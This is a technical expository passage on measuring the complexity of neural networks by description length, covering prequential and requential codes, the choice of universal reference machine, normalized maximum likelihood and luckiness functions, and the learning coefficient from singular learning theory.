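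A more serious limitation is that the code depends on the regularity that the learner has to discover, as well as on the learner itself. $T(\theta \mid X)$ averages over the true distribution of labels for these inputs, so anyone who could use the code would already know how labels depend on pictures. If the pictures completely determine their labels, only one label sequence is possible. A deterministic algorithm then always produces the same weights, and $I_T$ is zero, however complicated the network. In general, $I_T$ can't exceed the uncertainty about the labels that remains once someone has seen the pictures, which is small for clear photographs of cats and trucks.

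### Regret and the generalization gap

Yang and colleagues tested whether the regret tracks the generalization gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three depths, three strengths of weight decay, three batch sizes, four seeds and five random subsets of 15,000 images. They analyzed only the networks with training accuracy above 85%. The table gives Pearson correlations with the gap, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation.

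| Measure | Gap in loss | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Estimated information in the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Information in weights and internal signals combined | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The last two rows come from a 2023 paper by Kawaguchi and colleagues. Yang and colleagues reproduced its grid of settings and image subsets. They attribute the weak result for the weights alone to the difficulty of estimating information in so many dimensions. The regret's lead over the combined measure is much smaller. On CIFAR-100 they trained 99 networks and again found correlations of about 0.9 or higher, but the rival estimates did not finish within 48 hours. Three of the networks had negative regret, but the theorem does not apply to them because overly strong weight decay had kept their training accuracy below 25%.

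Some of the correlation is arithmetic. If $E$ is the excess description length, the definitions give

$$\frac{R}{n} = \frac{E}{n} + (\text{test loss} - \text{training loss})$$

For network A above, the regret is 1.4 bits per label, of which 0.7 is the generalization gap. If $E/n$ varied little among the 540 networks, the correlation would be close to 1 whether or not the regret measured complexity. A sharper test would correlate the gap with $E/n$ alone. The experiment does show that the gap can be estimated well without setting test examples aside, because the prequential code tests each network on labels it has not yet been trained on.

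### Requential coding

A prequential message also includes whatever is unpredictable in the data. This adds little for image labels but more for text, much of which even a perfect model can't predict. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this extra length by encoding a network that learns from its own output.

The network to be encoded is called the student. At each step it generates a numbered list of candidate training batches, which the receiver can reproduce from the shared random seed. A second network, the teacher, typically trained on real data, selects one candidate by a rule that makes the selected batch look like a random sample from the teacher. The sender transmits only its number, and both parties train their copies of the student on that batch. The receiver never needs the teacher. If $Q_t$ and $P_t$ are the teacher's and student's distributions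 at step $t$, the total length is approximately

$$L_{\text{req}} \approx \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$$

with a small overhead for each batch. Suppose the student gives two possible words probabilities of 1/2 each, while the teacher gives them 3/4 and 1/4. Sending a particular word with the student's predictions takes 1 bit, but the divergence is only 0.19 bits. Where student and teacher agree, the selection takes almost nothing.

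For models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens of text or image data, the requential code length per token was one to two orders of magnitude below the prequential one. The full prequential message was longer than the raw 32-bit weights. Subtracting the final loss shortened the prequential estimate, but it was still longer than the requential one. Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was typically several times larger across four groups of datasets. The two estimates correlated well, especially within each group, but the researchers warn that this isn't guaranteed.

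Qiu and colleagues found that, at equal loss, requential coding described larger models in fewer bits, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. Codes with a fixed number of bits per weight always give the opposite ranking. Larger models learn more from each example and so need less guidance from the teacher. But decoding with a larger student also uses more computation, and Qiu and colleagues think it plausible that small models would compress further if larger ones helped to encode their training data. The ranking may therefore depend partly on which network is used for decoding.

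The shared protocol still contains the student's architecture and initial weights, the update rule, the seed, the batch size and the number of steps. The teacher is also a choice. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code without loss of performance by averaging the teacher's weights over time, and by periodically resetting the teacher to the student and retraining it to its previous loss. They expect better teachers to shorten it further. The code also describes the student rather than the originally trained network, and its length includes information that the student later forgets.

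### Less arbitrary, or relative to the learner?

Finzi and colleagues accept that such lengths are relative. They consider programs that run within a time limit, and define the *epiplexity* of data as the length of the program that gives the shortest total description. They estimate it with prequential or requential coding. Data that look random to one observer may have structure for another with more computation. The estimate also depends on how the data are arranged. Given enough computation, models trained on chess games with the final board placed before the moves had a higher loss but learned more structure than models trained with the board placed after them.

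There is a case for letting the learner define the code. Someone who asks why a kind of network generalizes has already specified the architecture and the optimizer, whereas the width of a Gaussian prior is often an extra choice made to measure description length. A prequential code also depends on the networks only through their predictions, so it wastes no bits on the order of their hidden units.

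Prequential code lengths can predict which cue the same learner will use. *A Compression Perspective* tested this on pictures of colored digits, labeled by whether the digit is at least 5. In one version, color alone predicts the label 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits per label. Suppose a network that uses color takes 100 bits to describe, and one that uses shape takes 2,000 but leaves only 0.05 bits per label. Shape then gives the shorter total after $1{,}900 / 0.76 = 2{,}500$ labels. The researchers measured such lengths by training on data in which only one cue was informative, then observed the dataset sizes at which networks trained on all the cues switched from one to another. Over many versions of the task, predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Both came from the same small network, so the result doesn't show whether a code from a different learner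 would have predicted the switches as well.

The main objection is circularity. A prequential code is short because the network predicts labels well before seeing them, and Blier and Ollivier themselves attribute its efficiency to generalization at every dataset size. Using the short code to explain why the network predicts the next picture's label well therefore comes close to saying that it does so because it predicted the previous labels well. The short code proves that the labels contain a regularity, but it doesn't explain why this learner finds it quickly.

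The length of a prequential code depends on how well the learner suits the data. Convolutional networks detect patterns among neighboring pixels, and they gave shorter codes than fully connected networks in Blier and Ollivier's tests. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would remove most of this advantage. A fully connected network with random initial weights treats all pixels alike, so without data augmentation its expected codelength would stay the same.

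## Can one reference machine be singled out?

The invariance theorem applies equally to all universal machines, even one with a million random bits built in. Deciding which of two similar networks is simpler therefore requires some other reason to prefer one machine. Müller looked for such a reason in how machines emulate one another, starting from the idea that contrived machines should be hard to emulate.

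### A random walk among machines

A machine $C$ emulates a machine $D$ if there is an interpreter for $D$ on $C$. The machine with the million random bits can emulate an ordinary one after reading a single bit, but an ordinary machine must read about a million bits to emulate it.

Müller uses this asymmetry to define a random walk. It starts at a universal machine, which receives one random bit. After reading a bit, a machine behaves like a new machine that takes only the remaining input, so the walk moves to that new machine, where the process repeats. At least one of the two bits leads to a machine that is still universal. If both do, the walk takes either with equal probability, and if only one does, it takes that one.

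If the walk settled down, it would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started. These shares are called a stationary distribution. Suppose there were only two machines, a natural one $N$ and a contrived one $B$. The walk always moves from $B$ to $N$, but it moves to $B$ on only one in 1,000 of the steps it takes from $N$. For the shares to stay constant, the walk must enter $B$ as often as it leaves, so $B$'s share is a thousandth of $N$'s. The walk then spends about 99.9% of its time at $N$.

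With a share $\mu(U)$ for every universal machine $U$, one could average over all of them:

$$P(s) = \sum_U \mu(U)\,P_U(s), \qquad K(s) = -\log_2 P(s)$$

Here $P_U(s)$ is the probability that $U$ prints the string $s$ when its input is random. Contrived machines would contribute little to the average, and nobody would have to choose a reference machine.

But Müller proves that the walk over all universal machines has no stationary distribution. He constructs an infinite chain of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, in which $M_i$ first reads $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, it then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. Every machine in the chain is universal, because a run of zeros turns it into the ordinary one. The chance that $M_i$ turns into $M_{i+1}$ is $1 - 2^{-i}$, which is 1/2 for $M_1$, 3/4 for $M_2$ and 7/8 for $M_3$. The chance of moving on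 every time is the product of these chances, about 0.29.

A walk that starts at $M_1$ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning. Since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, it visits each one only finitely often. Its long-run share of time at every machine is zero, so these shares do not form a probability distribution over the machines.

### Restricted classes of machines

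The machines in the chain look contrived, so one might exclude them. Müller gives an example of a smaller class in which the walk has a stationary distribution. The class is defined using a universal machine $U$ and a reset word of, say, ten bits. Each machine in the class works as before until the reset word occurs in its input, and then behaves like $U$. Wherever the walk is, the next ten bits are the reset word with probability at least 1/1,024. The walk therefore keeps returning to $U$, which is why the stationary distribution exists.

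However, this approach still requires choosing a machine, namely $U$. The version of $U$ in this class has a share of at least 1/1,024, so by one of Müller's inequalities, the averaged complexity of any string is at most ten bits more than its complexity on that machine. If $U$ has a particular network built in and describes it in one bit, the averaged complexity of that network is at most 11 bits.

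Averaging over machines removes some quirks of single machines. For example, 10111 may be less complex than its inverse, 01000, on one machine. The two strings have the same averaged complexity if the class of machines has a stationary distribution and contains, for every machine, another that prints the inverted output.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller's other argument doesn't need the chain. Given any computable permutation of the set of all strings, each machine $C$ has a renamed version that runs $C$ and then applies the permutation to the output. If $C$ turns into $D$ on reading a bit, the renamed $C$ turns into the renamed $D$. A walk over the renamed machines therefore has the same probabilities as the original walk. If one class of machines has a stationary distribution, so does the renamed class, and the walk gives no reason to prefer either class.

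Müller treats renaming as a change in how strings represent objects. His example is a box of gas, whose state one can write as positions followed by velocities or as velocities followed by positions. One can likewise list a network's weights from the first layer to the last or from the last to the first. A computable renaming converts one format into the other, and a network's complexity may differ between them.

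Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, but only part of this is a theorem. He proves that his own walk fails on the set of all universal machines, and that no class on which it works is unique. Renaming the machines preserves which ones emulate which, and by what strings. This symmetry also rules out any other method that uses only those facts, because such a method can't distinguish a machine from its renamed versions and so can't select exactly one.

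A method could use other facts, though, such as how a machine is built. For example, it could choose the universal machine with the fewest rules in some standard format. Müller's argument suggests the objection that the format and the way of reading a machine's output are also choices. Whether such choices are arbitrary is a matter of interpretation, and he offers no proof that covers every possible method.

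The argument also doesn't show that the ambiguity is large. If a program of $r$ bits can carry out a renaming, the renaming adds at most about $r$ bits to any string's complexity. Reversing the order of a network's layers takes only a short program. Swapping the string of a very simple network with that of a very complex one takes a long program, because the program has to contain a description of the complex string. Ordinary changes of format therefore can't reverse large gaps in complexity. However, the lengths of these programs also depend on the choice of machine.

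Müller has since taken a different approach. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) debates a theory of his in which algorithmic probability determines what an observer experiences next. The theory keeps only statistical claims that hold for every universal machine. In practice these mostly concern long strings, with no exact threshold for how long is enough. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help to compare two particular networks, because for any two strings some universal machine reverses their order.

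### Short interpreters and natural encodings

A more common proposal is to call a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this test is circular, since one would want the agreed machine to be the most natural one. They reply that the exact choice hardly matters as long as all natural machines have short interpreters for one another.

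Requiring a short interpreter in one direction is not enough, as two contrived machines show. One is the earlier machine with the million random bits. The other is a codebook machine of the kind described earlier, whose codebook is a fixed Gaussian code for the weights and whose password is a million zeros.

| Contrived machine | Its interpreter on an ordinary machine | An ordinary machine's interpreter on it |
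|---|---|---|
| Built-in random string | About a million bits | 1 bit |
| Codebook and password | Short | About a million bits |

The codebook machine passes the test as Rathmanner and Hutter state it, even though the codebook alone determines how it ranks networks whose codes are shorter than the password. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions, which would exclude both machines.

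Suppose the limit is $c$ bits in each direction. Any two admitted machines can then emulate each other through the reference machine, with interpreters of at most $2c$ bits, so they agree on every ranking where the gap is more than $4c$ bits. If $c$ is 500, a gap of more than 2,000 bits is enough, which would settle most comparisons between large language models, but not the 433-bit gap that Bornschein and colleagues measured between networks for colored digits.

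The result still depends on the reference machine. If the reference machine is the one with the built-in random string, machines that share this string pass the test and ordinary ones fail.

Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, as a fairly unbiased reference. Hiding a long string inside a new programming language doesn't shorten the string's description by this measure, because the string reappears when the program is translated into assembly. But processors have different instruction sets, and designers add instructions for tasks they care about. Some recent processors, for example, have instructions for multiplying matrices, the main operation in a neural network.

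Their other suggestion is to argue for a natural encoding instead of a natural machine. A universal machine takes a string that encodes another machine and does what that machine would do. Two universal machines that use the same encoding therefore give the same output for every input, so every object has the same complexity on both. Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing how to encode machines as strings, and people may find it easier to agree on an encoding.

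Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the core problem remains. Chaitin's dialects of LISP illustrate the problem, since all are sensible encodings but their constants differ widely.

### What a badly chosen machine can do

Leike and Hutter compare the effects of a bad machine on a predictor and on an agent. On a computable sequence, Solomonoff prediction makes at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity in errors. Switching to another machine changes this bound by at most a constant.

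No such guarantee holds for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions to maximize expected reward under a universal prior over environments. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives a high probability to an environment in which any departure from the policy means zero reward forever. As long as the agent expects more than some small reward $\varepsilon$ from the policy, it never departs from it, so it never learns that departing would not end its reward. In a task that rewards correct predictions of a binary symbol, such an agent can get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

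Requiring short interpreters in both directions doesn't exclude this machine. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,000, this machine can emulate the ordinary one with an interpreter of only 10 bits. The interpreter in the other direction mainly describes the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, so it is short if the policy is simple.

The predictor is better protected from a bad reference machine than the agent is, because it sees the correct answer whatever it predicted, while the agent sees only the results of its own actions. A network that learns from labelled pictures is in the predictor's position. A bad machine can make the network's description misleadingly long or short, but the labels still correct the network's predictions.

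### Averaging over small machines

Delahaye and Zenil tried to identify natural machines by experiment. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines with a particular, very small number of internal states and symbols. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. They counted how often the machines produced each string and treated frequent strings as simple. They did the same with the 256 simplest cellular automata, which repeatedly update a row of cells by a fixed rule. If different kinds of machine produced strings with similar frequencies, those machines would count as natural, and their shared ranking of strings would be a stable measure of complexity.

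For strings of three bits, the Turing machines printed 000 and 111 about 44% of the time each, 010 and 101 about 5% each, and each of the other four strings at most 1.4% of the time. Delahaye and Zenil grouped each string with its reversed and inverted forms, and the groups had the same order of frequency in the cellular automata's output. This agreement is weak evidence, because three groups have only six possible orders.

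*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to all Turing machines with five states and two symbols. There are about 27 trillion of them, though symmetries made it unnecessary to run them all. The results cover every string of up to 11 bits and most strings of 12 to 16 bits, whereas a single network weight at the usual precision has 32 bits. Adding a sixth state would multiply the number of machines by about 3,600, so the method can't reach whole networks.

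The researchers also had to choose the type of Turing machine, the way to read its output and a time limit. They stopped each run after 500 steps, although one five-state machine was known to halt only after 47 million steps. The average also gives every rule table the same weight. In effect, the experiment uses one reference machine whose programs are rule tables of about 45 bits each, so it still involves a choice of machine.

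Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, applied the method to a high-level programming language. Their results did not always correlate with those from simpler models such as the small machines. They suggest that some models may need many more programs before their frequencies converge.

Müller's renaming argument would apply even if the machines agreed perfectly. If the outputs of every Turing machine and cellular automaton were renamed in the same way, the machines would agree just as well, but on a different ranking. Agreement supports a ranking only if there is already a reason to read the outputs in the usual way.

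### The machine as prior knowledge

Another response is to stop looking for a neutral machine and treat the choice of machine as a statement of prior knowledge. Solomonoff came to hold this view, and Wallace and Dowe argue for it in minimum message length theory, which is closely related to minimum description length.

Choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a prior, by a representation theorem given in *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026). A Solomonoff predictor based on a universal machine is also a weighted average over a broad class of hypotheses, with the prior as the weights. According to the theorem, every universal machine corresponds to some computable choice of weights, and every such choice corresponds to some machine.

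The weights also measure how much the knowledge helps. If a hypothesis has weight $w$, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits on any data. Suppose a hypothesis about images relies on patterns among neighboring pixels. A general-purpose language might give it a weight of $2^{-1000}$, and a language with built-in commands for such patterns $2^{-10}$. The excess loss is then at most 1,000 bits with the first language and 10 bits with the second. Over the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, the two limits differ by about 0.02 bits per label.

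Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to add knowledge without changing the machine. One can give the knowledge to the machine as extra input when measuring complexity, or place it before the data as if it were earlier observations. They suggest that if the knowledge included all of science, the combined sequence would be so long that the choice of machine would hardly affect predictions.

This works only if people fix the machine before the knowledge and the data. Sterkenburg notes that for any particular sequence, however long, two machines chosen afterwards can give description lengths that differ by any amount. People also have to decide what the knowledge includes. If it included a pretrained network, for example, the description length would leave out that network's bits.

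*Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026) points out that any selection method someone can run has to choose a particular machine or computable code.

Sterkenburg is skeptical that a natural machine would help to explain generalization. He writes that arguments for such a machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions that help with some data and hurt with others. He also points out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff prediction for some universal machine and some limit on computation, so we learn little about a neural network by calling it such an approximation.

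Sterkenburg applies this to the finding by Mingard and colleagues that networks with random weights favor functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. He considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use in treating this bias as a stand-in for one universal preference for simplicity. In his view, once the bias has been identified, researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

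If the reference machine expresses prior knowledge, two people who know different things can properly assign different description lengths to the same network. Neither length alone explains why the network predicts well. A full explanation must also include the reason that a reference machine on which the network has a short description suits the pictures the network labels.

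## Can a class of networks supply its own code?

Someone who asks why a certain kind of network generalizes has usually fixed the architecture already. The networks with that architecture form a class, and statisticians have principles for deriving a code from the class itself, without a reference machine. Grünwald presents the best-known of these principles as a remedy for early work on minimum description length (MDL), in which some researchers encoded hypotheses with any code that seemed reasonable. Jorma Rissanen, who founded the field, first proposed a code for hypotheses that minimizes the worst-case total length, but it required dividing the hypotheses into a grid, which is cumbersome and not always feasible. His later method, complete by 1996, encodes the labels in one part with a code built from the whole class, without encoding a hypothesis.

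### The normalized maximum likelihood code

Every sequence of labels $y^n$ has a best-fitting network in the class, with weights $\hat\theta(y^n)$ that give the sequence its highest probability. These highest probabilities can't serve as a code directly. Each sequence uses a different network, so together they add up to more than one. The normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code divides each of them by their sum $C$:

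$$P_{\text{NML}}(y^n \mid x^n) = \frac{p_{\hat\theta(y^n)}(y^n \mid x^n)}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_{z^n} p_{\hat\theta(z^n)}(z^n \mid x^n)$$

The labels then take as many bits as the best-fitting network would need, plus $\log_2 C$.

Suppose the class contains only networks that ignore the picture and give "cat" the same probability every time. For two pictures, each of a cat or a dog, $C$ is 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5.

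| Labels | Highest probability | NML probability | NML codelength | Excess over best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cat | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| dog, dog | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| cat, dog | 1/4 | 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| dog, cat | 1/4 | 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 1.32 bits |

The excess is $\log_2 C$ for every sequence. Shtarkov proved in 1987 that no other code has a worst-case excess this small. Because the NML probabilities sum to one, any other code must give at least one sequence a lower probability than the NML code, and its excess on that sequence is larger than $\log_2 C$. For example, sending one bit per label takes 2 bits more than the best network when both pictures show cats.

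The NML code depends only on the predictions that the class can make, so rescaling or reordering a network's weights has no effect on it. It can also distinguish between classes with the same number of parameters. Grünwald compares two models of how bright a light of intensity $x$ looks, Fechner's $a\ln(x+b)$ and Stevens' $ax^b$, both with random noise. When researchers generated samples of four points from Fechner's model, Stevens' model fitted them better in 67% of the trials. Stevens' model can fit more patterns, so it has a larger $C$, which lengthens its NML code.

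However, $\log_2 C$ is the complexity of the whole class, so it is the same for every network in it. If two networks in the class fit the training labels perfectly but disagree about a new picture, the NML code gives no basis for choosing between them. Grünwald also warns that the simple form of the method covers only a finite number of classes that satisfy certain regularity conditions.

### When the class can fit any labels

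Suppose there are $n$ training inputs and $K$ possible labels for each, and that for every one of the $K^n$ labellings the class contains a network that gives it a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Large networks come close to this. They can fit random labels, and once a network classifies every training input correctly, multiplying its output weights by a large number pushes all the probabilities towards 1. Each term of the sum then lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and 1, so

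$$(1-\varepsilon)\,K^n \le C \le K^n$$

and the codelength of every labelling is within $-\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ of $n \log_2 K$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that margin is 0.015 bits.

On MNIST, the NML code for such a class therefore takes 199,000 bits for either the true labels or random ones, as many as sending the labels with no network at all. To match the 4,100 bits of Blier and Ollivier's prequential code on labels that the class fits perfectly, $C$ would have to be about $2^{4{,}100}$. The class could then fit at most that many of the roughly $2^{199{,}000}$ labellings perfectly. Classical learning theory requires this kind of restriction, but large networks violate it.

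The NML code is still optimal in Shtarkov's worst-case sense. A prequential code that saves 195,000 bits on the true labels must use longer strings for other labellings, nearly all of which look like noise and will never occur. The worst-case criterion gives those labellings the same importance as the true one.

The problem also occurs when the outputs are real numbers. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, consider linear regression with more features than observations. The class can fit any outputs exactly, and $C$ is infinite. Restricting the outputs to a bounded range makes $C$ finite, but it then measures only the volume of the allowed outputs and does not depend on the features.

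### Luckiness functions

Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe a repair. The user gives every network a weight $v(\theta)$, which can't be negative, and the code becomes

$$P_v(y^n \mid x^n) = \frac{\max_\theta\, p_\theta(y^n \mid x^n)\, v(\theta)}{\sum_{z^n} \max_\theta\, p_\theta(z^n \mid x^n)\, v(\theta)}$$

They call $v$ a luckiness function, because the user is lucky if a network to which $v$ gives a high weight happens to fit the data. These weights needn't sum to one or represent a belief. A user may favor networks with few nonzero parameters, hoping they will predict well enough for now, while expecting larger networks to do better with more data.

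When a class can fit every labelling, $v$ alone determines the codelengths. For example, 30 pictures with two possible labels each have $2^{30}$ labellings. Suppose $v$ is 1 for a network that fits one labelling perfectly and $2^{-20}$ for the networks that fit the others. The denominator is then about $2^{10}$, so the favored labelling takes about 10 bits instead of 30, while each of the others still takes about 30. A user could choose a different $v$ to give any other labelling the 10-bit code instead.

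The repair therefore means choosing a code again. With $v = e^{-c\sum\theta^2}$ for some constant $c$, the best network under the code is the one weight decay would select, and with $v = e^{-c\sum|\theta|}$ it is the one an L1 penalty would select. These are the Gaussian and Laplace codes again, which can rank the same networks in opposite orders.

Grünwald and Roos accept that the user has to choose $v$ and that the choice is often partly subjective, but they propose defaults. If $C$ is finite and the user has no relevant knowledge or preference, they generally recommend equal weights. For class labels $C$ is at most $K^n$, so this default again gives the code that compresses nothing. If $C$ is infinite, they set aside the first few observations and let $v(\theta)$ be the probability that $\theta$ gives to those. This wouldn't help with labels either, because the class can fit the first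 few labels together with any labelling of the rest, so each remaining label would still take $\log_2 K$ bits.

### A repaired code for linear models

Dwivedi and colleagues work out what a luckiness function can achieve for linear models. They assume the outputs are a linear function of $d$ features plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Their luckiness functions penalize large weights in the same way as ridge regression, which is weight decay for linear models. They chose ridge regression because it is easy to compute and predicts well.

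The penalty may have a different strength in each principal direction of the data. A single strength for all directions would compress less, while an arbitrary matrix of strengths could take more bits to send than the data. Their measure, MDL-COMP, takes the code in this family with the smallest average excess over the code of the true distribution, and adds the bits needed to send the penalty strengths. Per observation, the average excess is

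$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,d)} \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\rho_i w_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ measures how much the data vary in direction $i$, and $w_i$ is the true weight in that direction. A direction where $\rho_i w_i^2/\sigma^2$ is 15 adds 2 bits to the total over all observations, and a direction whose true weight is zero adds nothing. Including the penalty strengths changes each logarithm to $\log_2(\rho_i + \sigma^2/w_i^2)$.

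In simulations with 200 observations and independent features, MDL-COMP grew roughly in proportion to the number of features $d$ up to 200, and only about as fast as $\log d$ beyond that. A rough calculation explains the slower growth. When $d$ is much larger than $n$, each $\rho_i$ is about $d$ and each $w_i^2$ is about $1/d$ of the squared length of the true weight vector. Their product doesn't grow with $d$, so the average excess levels off, and the remaining $\log d$ comes from the bits needed to send the penalty strengths. Dwivedi and colleagues leave out the bits for rounding those strengths. With fewer features than observations, including the rounding bits would add about $\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits in total, as many as the classical formula assigns to $d$ parameters.

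The formula contains the true weights, so nobody can compute it for real data. The researchers therefore tested a practical version of MDL-COMP with one penalty strength for all directions. On 19 public datasets, the penalties it selected tended to predict better than those chosen by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data) when data were scarce, and the advantage shrank as the data grew. The researchers also compared the two methods at predicting brain activity from video at 50 locations, using 7,200 observations and 1,280 features. Cross-validation did slightly better at most locations, but the practical MDL-COMP tended to be better by larger margins at the others.

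These results show that a class able to fit anything can still have a finite and useful complexity. But that complexity depends on both the class and a family of luckiness functions, which the researchers chose partly for its record of good predictions. Grünwald and Roos point out that, for a linear model with known noise, a Gaussian luckiness function gives exactly the same code as a Gaussian prior. A family of Laplace-shaped functions would generally give a different complexity.

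### The share of weight space

A different principle takes the code from the space of possible weights. Suppose sender and receiver share a long list of random weight settings, and the sender transmits the position of the first one that predicts nearly as well as the trained network. If one setting in 1,000 does, the position is typically around 1,000 and takes about 10 bits. In general the cost is about

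$$-\log_2 \frac{V(\varepsilon)}{V_{\text{total}}}$$

where $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of settings whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $V_{\text{total}}$ is the volume of all allowed settings. Rescaled and reordered versions of a network all count towards the same volume, so they no longer have different lengths.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, describes how this volume shrinks as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ approaches zero:

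$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number that adds a slowly changing correction. Halving the tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits. In a classical model with $d$ parameters, the loss rises quadratically in every direction from a single best setting. The settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with width proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$.

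Now take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, whose predictions depend only on the product $ab$. Suppose the best product is zero and any other adds $(ab)^2$ to the expected loss. A setting is within the tolerance if $|ab| \le t$, where $t = \sqrt\varepsilon$. Consider the quarter of the square where both weights are positive. If $a$ is at most $t$, every value of $b$ qualifies, and otherwise $b$ can be at most $t/a$. The share of qualifying settings is therefore

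$$\int_0^1 \min\!\left(1, \frac{t}{a}\right) da = t + t\ln\frac{1}{t} = \sqrt\varepsilon\left(1 + \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)$$

and the other three quarters give the same share by symmetry. So $\lambda$ is 1/2, with $m = 2$, although $d/2$ is 1. The table compares this model with a classical one whose excess loss is $a^2 + b^2$.

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Cost when the loss is $(ab)^2$ | Cost when the loss is $a^2+b^2$ |
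|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 bits | 7.0 bits |
| 0.0001 | 4.2 bits | 13.6 bits |
| 0.000001 | 7.0 bits | 20.3 bits |

An extra weight can even shorten the description. If the model had only the weight $a$ and an excess loss of $a^2$, its description would take 10 bits at the smallest tolerance in the table. With $b$ added, the predictions go wrong only if both weights move away from zero, so the description takes only 7.0 bits. A code with a fixed number of bits per weight would make the description longer when $b$ was added.

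Volume also gives different code lengths to functions within one class, which the NML code doesn't do. If the best product were 1/4 instead of zero, the qualifying share would be about $1.39\sqrt\varepsilon$. At the smallest tolerance, the function with product 1/4 takes 9.5 bits, compared with 7.0 for the function with product zero.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves that a two-part code based on such volumes exists. Its excess over the code of the true distribution is

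$$\lambda \log_2 n - (m-1)\log_2\log_2 n$$

up to a constant. The proof uses a tolerance proportional to $1/n$. A coarser tolerance would lengthen the encoding of the $n$ examples by more than it saves on the weights, and a finer one would spend bits on precision that $n$ examples can't justify.

That $\lambda$ can be far below $d/2$ helps explain why the classical formula gives 16 times the length of the actual variational message for the LeNet-like network on MNIST. For $\lambda\log_2 n$ to fit within that message of 22,200 bits, $\lambda$ would have to be below about 1,400, compared with about 22,000 for $d/2$.

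### What the learning coefficient leaves open

The random settings in the shared list must be drawn from some distribution. Suppose one person draws them uniformly and another uses a prior whose density is everywhere within a factor $r$ of the uniform one. Their probabilities for the near-optimal region differ by at most a factor of $r$, so their codelengths differ by at most $\log_2 r$ bits, however small the tolerance, and the learning coefficient is the same for both. Grünwald and Roos give the corresponding result for classical models, where any continuous and strictly positive prior or luckiness function leaves the term $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ unchanged.

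This guarantee resembles the invariance theorem, and its constant can also be large. If the two densities differ by up to a factor of two for each weight, the constant can reach a million bits for a network with a million weights. With a learning coefficient of 500, each doubling of the data adds 500 bits to the leading term, so it takes 2,000 doublings to add a million. Much of the constant cancels in a comparison of two networks with weights of similar sizes, but no theorem establishes how much.

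A prior that isn't smooth can change the learning coefficient itself. If half the prior probability lies on $a = 0$ exactly, as in a code for pruned networks, then the function with $ab = 0$ never takes more than one bit to encode, and its learning coefficient is zero. The encoding by Lan and colleagues, which writes weights as fractions, also gives positive probability to exact values.

The result also depends on how the architecture turns weights into functions. A model with one coefficient $c$ between −1 and 1 and an excess loss of $c^2$ has a learning coefficient of 1/2. A second model stores a weight $a$ in the same range and sets $c = a^3$. It can compute exactly the same functions, so its NML code is identical. But its excess loss is $a^6$, so the qualifying share is $\varepsilon^{1/6}$ and the learning coefficient is 1/6. At a tolerance of one millionth, the function $c = 0$ takes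 10 bits in the first model and 3.3 in the second.

The data matter too, because they determine the expected loss. The same weights can have different learning coefficients on two tasks, and the preferred solution can change with the number of examples. Suppose one solution has $\lambda = 10$ and another has $\lambda = 50$ but needs 0.001 fewer bits per example. The second gives the shorter total description only after about 780,000 examples. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and that the class contains the true distribution. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* acknowledges that assuming independence is a severe weakness for language.

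### Compressing language models

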